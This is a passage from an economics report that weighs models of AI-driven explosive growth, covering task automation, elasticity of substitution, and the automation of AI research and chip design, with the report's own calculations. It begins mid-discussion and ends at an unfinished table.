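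The lower bounds also rely on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing tend to be easy for people but hard for machines.

### Infinite productivity at some tasks

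The model also gives a limit on what AI could add by becoming perfect at some tasks and useless at the rest. Suppose the tasks it masters account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks contributes to Y^((σ−1)/σ) in proportion to its share of costs, so before AI arrives

Y_old^((σ−1)/σ) = s × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

The first term on the right comes from the tasks AI is about to master. As the output of those tasks goes to infinity, the negative exponent takes that term to zero. If the output of the other tasks stays the same, only the second term is left:

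Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain:

Y_new ÷ Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), so at σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would raise American output by 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income, so s is one third. They put the gain from automating all of it at 18%, though their formula gives 19% (1.5^0.43 = 1.19). The table extends the calculation and adds the share of tasks, weighted by cost, that AI would have to master for a 30% gain. The numbers are this report's own calculations from the formula, except for some of the software and cognitive-work figures.

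| σ | Gain from software (s = 2%) | Gain from all cognitive work (s = one third) | Output if s = 95% (today = 1) | s needed for a 30% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 2.1 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 3.6 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 20 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 8,000 | 8% |

At σ = 0.3, AI could meet the definition of explosive growth for one year if, within that year, it became infinitely productive at tasks making up 46% of costs. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work would not be enough, because it would raise output by only 19%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, and then the effect would end.

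Jones's essay has a similar example in which cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs. Replacing all of that work raises GDP by 19%, according to *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The 19% gain is consistent with σ = 0.2. With σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35% (own arithmetic: 2^0.25 = 1.19; 2^0.43 = 1.35).

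These gains depend heavily on σ, as the table shows. They exclude any benefit from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, so they understate what a flexible economy could gain over several years.

### An estimate for the next ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, asked what AI is likely to do within a decade. His paper of that year, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule known as Hulten's theorem, which Liang Jie (2026) explains in a Chinese essay on AI and growth:

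gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He treats this as an upper estimate.

Philippe Aghion, who co-wrote the 2017 chapter, and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu later in 2024, questioning his choice of data. According to Jones and Tonetti, they estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That adds up to about 7% over a decade, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure (own arithmetic: 1.007^10 = 1.07).

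They disagree mostly about what to put into the formula. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25%, or 2.3% a year for ten years, though the rule is only reliable for small changes. Acemoglu's number therefore mainly reflects his forecast that businesses will use AI for few tasks and save modestly on each. We can learn little from it about how the economy would respond to AI that could do most work. But even with Aghion and Bunel's larger figure, American growth per person would rise only from about 2% to 2.7%.

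### Two simulated futures

All these estimates treat the set of automated tasks as given. In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti let it grow. In their model, part of each year's output funds research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. As wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. New ideas become harder to find at about the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu assume.

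Jones and Tonetti run this model from 2020 in two versions. People improve by 0.5% a year in both. In the slower version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017.

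| American income per person | Past pattern continues | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| By 2060 | 13% above its old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

According to the paper's introduction, growth in the slower version reaches only 2.5% by 2075, but the labels on its chart show that rate nearer 2060 and 2.9% around 2080. Either way, an American starting work today would hardly notice the acceleration before retiring.

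The faster version accelerates much sooner but still takes decades to reach 30% annual growth. Growth averages about 14% a year in the 2040s, so it would reach 30% only in the 2050s (own arithmetic from the chart, which shows income rising over the 2040s from 2.4 to 7.4 times the level implied by its old 2% trend, a 3.8-fold increase). This version also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, twice the actual long-run rate. It describes an economy in which every kind of machine, from tractors to hospital beds, has already been improving as quickly as computers. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

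They also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. They suggest some candidates that could take at least several decades, including comforting a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. In the slower version the choice makes no visible difference for about 75 years, because the economy still has plenty of other tasks to automate. After that the paths separate:

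- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes.
- If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.
- If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth climbs slowly towards 19% a year.

In the faster version, income becomes infinite before 2060 if the human share vanishes or shrinks towards zero. A permanent human share of 3% prevents this and eventually brings growth back down to 0.5%.

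The 19% figure is fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slower version and assume population growth of 1%. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, while 0.97 would give 32%, and at 1 or above growth would explode (own arithmetic for 0.90 and 0.97). In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti had Φ above 1.

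The forecast for the next few decades is steadier. The January version put income in 2060 at 19% above the old trend, the March version put it at 13%, and Jones's May slides put it at 15%. The faster scenario has changed more. In the slides, where it is called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. Income then rises ninefold in the 2040s, an average of 25% a year, so growth passes 30% before 2050 (own arithmetic).

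In the essay, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are also cautious, although they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

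### How soon the remaining tasks could go

Critics object that people may stop being the weak links much sooner than the slow simulation assumes. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the investor who writes the Bayesian Investor blog attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ, not to the rate of automation, but argues that σ will stop mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. He expects automation to come early enough for growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks machines will outperform people by about 2030 at every task on Jones and Tonetti's list that growth requires, and that general-purpose robots will arrive around the same time. He argues that AI changed the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early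 to show much of this change.

In the model, if labour's share of income stays constant, income per person grows at the rate at which people improve, plus the automation rate divided by (1−σ). For 30% annual growth, machines would have to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks every year, about ten times the historical 1.7% (own arithmetic, with continuous rates, σ = 0.3 and no other productivity growth: (26.2% − 0.5%) × 0.7 = 18%). At that pace, the share of tasks done by people would fall from its 2023 level of 19% to about 8% in five years.

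The model supports the blogger's reasoning. A low σ slows growth only while people are the weak links, and how long that lasts depends on the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti base on past data. But the blogger's date for general-purpose robots is also a forecast, and it isn't based on a comparable historical record. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they first completed a desert race in 2005. The blogger himself expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030.

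Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding output back. Jones's own reasoning supports this, since weak links are scarce and whoever removes one can earn a great deal. But companies have had this incentive all along, so the rate of automation since 1950 already includes its effect. For automation to speed up, AI would have to make that research more productive. Coey also notes that the model has no separate way for AI to improve itself, which could matter more than anything in the historical data.

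Coey would also add digital workers to the model as a third input that investment can increase. The model can already represent them as machines, and if they could do every task, that would be the model's full-automation case, in which growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti agree with Erdil and Besiroglu on that outcome and differ mainly over how many decades it would take to reach it.

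## The case that automating research is enough

A few million digital workers would add less than 0.1% to a human workforce of 3.6 billion. But they would outnumber the roughly 10,000 people employed by the frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, by several hundred to one (own arithmetic: 3 million ÷ 3.6 billion = 0.08%; 3 million ÷ 10,000 = 300). If AI took over research before most other work, it could speed up its own improvement, and growth might start to accelerate while people still did most of the economy's tasks.

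*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a growth model. The four economists who wrote it include Tom Davidson, who also wrote the Open Philanthropy report, and Anton Korinek. Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, but did this research before he moved there.

### Where the weights come from

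In the model, digital workers can do a share f of the tasks in each of four sectors. In software research, they find methods that let the same chips run more or better digital workers. In hardware research, they design chips that provide more computing per dollar. In general research, they raise productivity in the rest of the economy, and in production, they raise output directly. The extra output pays for more chips, which run more digital workers in all four sectors.

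With the authors' estimates, growth becomes hyperbolic if

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + f(output) > 1

As in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, the left side is the further rise that eventually follows an initial rise of 1%, here in the digital workforce. A simplified derivation reproduces all four weights (own derivation, with σ = 1 and a labour share of 0.6):

- **Software, 1.** One per cent more digital workers adds f(software) per cent to research effort. Returns to software research are about 1, so software improves by the same percentage, and the same chips can do that much more work.
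- **Hardware, 5.** Returns to chip research have been about 5. Doubling all the research ever done has therefore brought five doublings of performance, a 32-fold gain.
- **General research, 0.53.** Returns here are only 0.32, the figure from Bloom and colleagues that Erdil and Besiroglu also use. But a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output by 1.67%, because some of the extra output goes into new machines (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67; 0.32 × 1.67 = 0.53).
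- **Output, 1.** One per cent more digital workers first raises output by 0.6 × f(output) per cent. Investment in machines again multiplies the gain by 1.67, which cancels the 0.6.

Each threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the relevant weights. For example, if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to 7.53, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.53, or about 13%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with hardware returns of 3 (own arithmetic).

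| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed | Share needed if hardware returns are 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% | 18% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 25% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% | 33% |
| Software research alone | About 100% | About 100% |
| General research alone | Impossible | Impossible |

The lower value for hardware comes from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works. It starts from the same figure of about 5, but this counts every input to chip research, including equipment. If thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs, more thinking alone has returns of only about 3. The paper then adjusts this upwards, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and downwards, because easy improvements run out and chips may be nearing physical limits. The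 final estimate is comfortably above 1.

Hardware research therefore matters most in this model, even though public discussion of self-improving AI is mostly about software. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. The formula gives five times for that comparison, and close to ten only when chip research is compared with general research.

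Growth would pick up before automation reached the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In the simplified version above, long-run growth is multiplied by (1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.53f), so it doubles at 7% automation, close to the column's 8%. The multiple is 1.4 at 4% automation and about 9 at 12% (own arithmetic).

### A singularity in six years

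Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors. The model reaches a singularity, when its output becomes infinite, within six years. They calibrate the model to the very fast recent trends in AI. According to their column, the compute stock has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computation needed to train an AI model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

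Fully automating software research contributes exactly 1 to the formula, which alone would keep growth steady. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, including 0.25 from hardware. This combination would still pass the threshold if returns to software research were as low as 0.67 (own arithmetic: 1 − 0.33 = 0.67).

The simulation also assumes that AI workers are already as numerous as the people they replace when automation starts, so it does not address how many chips this would take. Five per cent of the world's workforce is 180 million people, so an economy would need about 180 million digital workers to take over 5% of production (own arithmetic). If it had only 1.8 million and gave them all of those tasks, output would fall by 13% (own arithmetic: 0.01^(0.6 × 0.05) = 0.87). Firms would instead keep people on the tasks and add the digital workers alongside them. If digital workers make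 up 1% of the labour on a task, doubling their number adds only about 1% to that labour, so the feedback through production would be far weaker than the formula implies.

Automating research would take far fewer digital workers than automating production, because far fewer people do research. A few million digital workers could replace every AI researcher many times over. The assumption is therefore reasonable for software research, but it leaves out most of the difficulty of automating production.

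High investment rates also help bring the date forward. A compute stock that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, the trend Erdil and Besiroglu cite, cheaper chips account for only a 1.3-fold rise, so spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). Companies can fund this for a while with investors' money. Later, the money would have to come from the extra output, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect that economic feedback loop to be slower than the one through software.

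### If human tasks hold research back

The thresholds are as low as 13% because the model sets σ at 1. Suppose AI does 13% of production tasks. At σ = 1, a thousand times as many digital workers would raise output by 71%, and a million times as many would almost triple it. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, no number of digital workers could raise output by more than 3.5% (own arithmetic, holding other inputs fixed: 1,000^(0.6 × 0.13) = 1.71; 1,000,000^0.078 = 2.94; (1 ÷ 0.922)^(0.3/0.7) = 1.035).

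Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps automating new tasks quickly enough.

How quickly is enough? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the answer for AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. If the digital workers had unlimited capacity, research could still go no faster than

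maximum research effort = human researchers × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

He sets σ at 0.61. At that value, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the maximum almost sixfold. At 0.3 it would rise 2.7-fold (own arithmetic). Progress can keep accelerating only if

yearly shrinkage of the human-only share > (1 − σ) × yearly growth of research effort

Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at AI laboratories, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The human-only share would therefore have to shrink by about 28% a year, or by 45% a year at σ = 0.3 (my calculation from his figures). Jones and Tonetti's historical figure for American business is 1.7% a year.

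Tadepalli estimates that the share of AI research that AI cannot yet do is shrinking by about 69% a year, after removing the part of recent progress that came from using more chips to train models (own conversion from his growth rates). He starts from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure the length of task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023. He uses the spread of task lengths in the tests to estimate that each doubling brings 60% of the remaining research work within reach.

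Even at σ = 0.3, that is fast enough. But the estimate uses a task's length as the only measure of how hard it is for AI. Deciding which of two projects to cancel may take a research director ten minutes and still be harder to automate than ten hours of programming. If a few short tasks like this one continue to require humans, the human-only share will stop shrinking long before the trend suggests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate.

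Their paper, whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, has one measure of how far automation has gone. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the August share held for all software research, it would add 0.26 to Davidson and colleagues' formula, in which the total must exceed 1.

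### How long the wait could be

Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinite output. The table gives rough estimates of this time from the simplified model above.

| Share of tasks automated in all four sectors | Years for growth to rise from 3% to 30% |
|---|---|
| 14% | 930 |
| 20% | 113 |
| 50% | 32 |

(Own calculation. It assumes that automation stops at the share shown, that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress if the technology is no harder to improve, and that the growth rates of software, chips and output are already in their long-run proportions. The growth rate then rises in proportion to output to the power 0.03, 0.27 or 0.93.)

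These long-run paths are not forecasts. The compute stock is now growing much faster relative to output than it does in them, and while that continued, the wait for 30% growth would be shorter. AI would presumably also take over more tasks along the way. But 13% automation is a poor guide to when 30% growth would arrive, because an economy could pass that mark and still grow at close to its usual rate for a generation.

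### Uncertain returns to software research

The argument is most sensitive to software returns if chips don't improve and AI can accelerate only through better software. In that case, returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli collects the published estimates, and most of their ranges include values above and below 1.

| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run AI at a given standard, cross-checked against training (his own) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
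| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, from a second group | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

He runs 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its range, and progress accelerates in 49% of them. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. In 80% of the simulations, progress is limited more by how quickly AI gets more research out of each chip than by the range of tasks it can do. Knowing exactly how quickly research per chip improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates.

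Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true figure could be higher or lower. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the figure. But software improved while laboratories were also adding chips very quickly, and some methods are only useful with large numbers of chips. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more computing. If so, returns would be lower than the history suggests when the number of chips is fixed, which is the case where the figure matters most.

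They also average three estimates of how fast progress could accelerate after full automation, and find that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But that average implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by more than two and a half, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed, the tenfold acceleration would take 1.9 years, and if it raised the speed by 41%, it would take 3.7 years (own arithmetic, replacing their λ of 1.40 with 1 and 0.5 and holding returns at 1.39).

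Current AI doesn't seem to have started this process. Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents became available, each point has added about 9%. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency makes research about 50% more productive, half the 100% needed (own arithmetic, with a doubling adding about 4.5 points: e^(0.09 × 4.5) = 1.5).

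The 9% is a rough estimate based partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and it has been rising. Two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, write in a METR research note (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The case would depend less on software if AI also improved chips. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that progress would accelerate through software alone, about 75% if AI also designed better chips, and about 90% if robots built the chips as well. These are judgements from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows the process. It is still plausible that the probability rises in this order, because AI could expand its own supply of chips if the factories were automated too.

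### Dividing research among millions

In the standard models, every doubling of researchers raises the speed of progress by the same percentage. If that percentage were 41%, having 300 times as many researchers would make progress 17 times as fast, and if it were 23%, five or six times as fast (own arithmetic: 300^0.5 ≈ 17; 300^0.3 ≈ 5.5).

Phil Trammell, now at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that the pattern would hold for such a large increase. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. AI research has similar delays. Some parts of an experiment can't start until earlier parts finish, and more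 chips can run more experiments at once without making any of them finish sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that training a leading model can take three months or more.

A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they found. In Trammell's model, research therefore depends on two things, the amount of research labour and the technology for dividing it up, and whichever is scarcer sets the pace. What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

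- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress explodes later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration.

Digital workers have some advantages over human ones. Copies of the same model can start work with the same knowledge and share their code and results immediately. They don't leave to found competitors, and each can become more intelligent over time. At present, though, copies share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

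Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects mainly to forecasts of the date, and his objection is strong because laboratories have been growing only two- or threefold a year. Their records are weak evidence of what happens when the number of researchers rises 300-fold at once. The actual increase may be even larger, since Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem to test how far adding researchers speeds up progress, but this has barely been studied.

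### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, millions of additional researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, a measure of how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They compared the computing used per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 with the price of computing relative to wages. In their basic version σ is 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily make up for scarce chips. In another version, which assumes that useful experiments have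 to grow along with the largest models, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more chips.

The data can't show which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, either result could be wrong.

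One reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that this has happened throughout the history of AI. But it doesn't help if experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, because better software then makes both more efficient in the same proportion, and the number of full-sized experiments a laboratory can run stays the same.

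It would help more if researchers got better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, or at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this second skill, often called research taste, in AI systems and human experts. One existing forecasting model simulates whether better taste alone could make AI progress accelerate without limit. With the new measurements, this happens in 88% of its simulations, up from 51%, but that result depends on assumptions about the parts of taste the test doesn't cover.

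A shortage of chips for experiments is therefore a serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. It is a weaker objection to the full model of Davidson and colleagues, in which AI also improves chips and the economy buys more of them. But an explosion that depends on those chips would be slower, because new chips take much longer to arrive than new software.

### From better AI to higher output

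Faster progress in AI would raise GWP only if the better systems were useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. A computer can check within hours whether a new training method works, so AI can practise such problems repeatedly. It gets much less practice at running a hospital ward or negotiating with a supplier. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving its own software while the economy grew little faster than before.

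If σ is below 1, a software explosion could fill data centres with brilliant AI researchers and still add only a few per cent to GWP until AI learned to do more of the work outside research. Davidson and colleagues' simulation largely rules out this outcome because it assumes that σ is 1 and that digital workers already do 5% of production.

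## How much the unautomated tasks hold back output

Suppose AI could do nine tenths of the world's work at almost no cost and people had to do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu, who think growth could well explode, gives a 27-fold rise in output. One from Jones and Tonetti, who expect a slow acceleration, gives only a 2.7-fold rise. Both formulas come from the same model of tasks and differ only in what happens to the workers and machines that AI replaces.

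### Where displaced workers go

In the earlier restaurant example, suppose σ is 0 and half the staff cook while the other half serve. If machines take over the cooking and the cooks go home, the waiters can serve no more dinners than before. If the cooks become waiters, the restaurant can serve twice as many.

Erdil and Besiroglu let the cooks become waiters throughout the economy. They start with a total stock of inputs, I, spread evenly over all tasks, so that output is A × I. AI then takes over a share f of the tasks and does them in practically unlimited quantity. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, those tasks drop out of the sum that determines output, because their exponent, ρ = (σ−1)/σ, is negative. The inputs they used move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I ÷ (1−f):

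Y_new = A × [(1−f) × (I/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Dividing by the old output, A × I, and simplifying gives the level effect, a one-time rise in output:

Y_new ÷ Y_old = (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

If AI does 90% of tasks, σ is 0.5, and all the inputs freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, output rises 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite productivity gives only a tenfold rise, because it leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged. Its exponent is therefore σ/(1−σ) rather than 1/(1−σ). The two results always differ by a factor of 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated, because the input to each remaining task grows by that factor when the freed inputs move.

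The difference is smaller but still large for Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, which they put at a third of all costs. With σ at 0.3, automating this work raises output by 19% if none of the resources it used move to the remaining tasks, and by 78% if all of them do (own arithmetic: 1.5^1.43 = 1.78).

Neither extreme is realistic. A displaced accountant can retrain as a carer but can't replace a machine such as a blast furnace. If the displaced workers moved to physical jobs and the machines stayed where they were, output would rise by 48%. (This is the report's own calculation. Physical work and machine work each earn a third of income, and the number of physical workers doubles, so output is (⅓ × 2^ρ + ⅓)^(1/ρ) = 1.48 with ρ = −2.33.) This assumes that the displaced workers are as good at their new jobs as the people already doing them. In the first year or two after a wave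 of automation, the gain would probably be nearer 19%.

Jones and Tonetti hold the other tasks fixed only in this exercise. In their account of the past and their simulations, workers move between tasks, and the effectiveness of labour follows the same formula as Erdil and Besiroglu's level effect. By ChatGPT's estimate, people's share of tasks in American private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. At a σ of 0.3, that fall alone would have made labour about six times as effective (own arithmetic: (0.67 ÷ 0.19)^1.43 = 6.0).

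If AI took over nine tenths of the tasks that people still do, the formula would give a further 27-fold rise. At the historical pace, with machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, this would take 135 years and add about 2.4% a year to growth. If the same automation took 12.5 years, it would add 30% a year (own arithmetic, assuming the stock of machines grows in step with output).

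### What the formula leaves out

Erdil and Besiroglu think that only a σ below about one third (a ρ below about −2) would rule out massive gains. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 is just below that threshold. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's set-up, even a σ of 0 would allow a tenfold gain from automating 90% of tasks, because all the workers and machines would move to the remaining tenth (this report's arithmetic: 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10). A low σ would therefore prevent a large gain only if the displaced workers and machines couldn't move to the remaining tasks, or if AI automated well under 90% of tasks.

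The authors consider this argument weaker than the ones that start from full automation, for three reasons. First, the formula treats the supply of AI labour as unlimited, although a limited number of chips can run only a limited number of digital workers. If AI added nine times as much input to each task as people had supplied, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Second, they have no good evidence for what f will be. Third, the formula doesn't specify how long automation takes. A 100-fold rise in output could sustain 30% annual growth for almost 18 years, but spread over 50 years it would add less than 10% a year (own arithmetic).

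The share f also has to be weighted by cost. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, every task starts with the same inputs, so a tenth of the tasks accounts for a tenth of the costs. In the actual economy, the share of tasks and the share of costs can differ widely. In 2023, machines did 81% of the tasks on ChatGPT's lists but accounted for only 42% of income. A forecast that AI will soon do half of all tasks is therefore hard to turn into a forecast of output unless it also gives the cost of those tasks.

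### Estimates of σ

Economists have rarely measured substitution between tasks. They have mostly measured how easily machines replace workers, and their estimates vary. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) compiles 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds that they differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how technology changes over time. Erdil and Besiroglu take a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 from this survey.

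A second survey, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, came to a lower figure. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues gathered 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average 0.9. They attribute this high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and a failure to account for how firms decide how much capital to use. Without these problems, the average falls to 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Jones and Tonetti also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 (Young, 2025) and 0.5 to 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval, 2021).

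All these numbers probably overstate substitution between tasks. Suppose a warehouse uses robots for shelving and people for packing, and robots become cheaper. More shelving robots help little if the packers can't keep up, so σ between the two tasks is low. But the warehouse may also buy robots that pack. An economist who saw it replace most of its staff would conclude that machines substitute easily for workers, even though shelving still can't substitute for packing. For partial automation by AI, the lower σ between tasks is the relevant one, because the remaining tasks are by definition those that firms can't automate. So even Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 may be too high, since it comes from estimates for machines and workers.

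Using data from European countries, Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds that computing, communications and intellectual property capital substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital complements it. AI belongs to the first group, so a single σ for all machines may understate how readily firms will replace workers with AI. But the warehouse problem applies here too. Firms may be using computers to take over one task after another, which would be evidence that automation can spread quickly, but not that more computing makes up for a shortage of nurses.

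Comparisons between groups of workers come closer to comparing tasks. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) dispute the usual view that σ between skilled and unskilled workers is above 1. By contrast, an Epoch AI article on remote work infers that remote work can easily replace in-person work. It estimates that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy in the most conservative case, and increase it more than tenfold in the case its author thinks more likely. If remote work is a third of all work, a tenfold gain requires a σ of at least 0.82, even if every displaced worker and machine can move to in-person work (own arithmetic: 1.5^(1/0.18) ≈ 10).

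That is a lot to infer from the kinds of work that have moved online so far. Firms replace the easiest things first, such as business trips and routine meetings, and their success with those is a poor guide to harder cases such as plumbing. Every estimate of σ has a similar problem, because it comes from fairly small changes in wages, prices or working habits, while the formulas apply it to a much larger change in which some tasks become practically free.

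### A check against the past

The history of automation gives another way to judge σ. At a σ of 0.3, automation accounts for the whole rise in the effectiveness of American labour since 1950, about 2.3% a year. At 0.6, it would have added more than 4% a year, so everything else that affects productivity would have had to lower it by about 2% a year for seven decades. At 0.87, automation would have added 13% a year, which is impossible to reconcile with the record (own arithmetic, dividing the yearly automation rate of 1.7% by 1−σ: 1.7 ÷ 0.4 = 4.3; 1.7 ÷ 0.13 = 13).

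This supports a low σ only if ChatGPT measured automation correctly. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, a σ of 0.6 would fit the past quite well, with automation adding 2.1% a year.

The table shows what the competing values imply. Its last column gives the share of remaining human tasks that AI would have to take over within a year for 30% growth, if workers and machines could move freely.

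| σ | Source | Output if AI does a third of tasks, other tasks unchanged (today = 1) | Output if workers and machines move | Remaining tasks AI must take over in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
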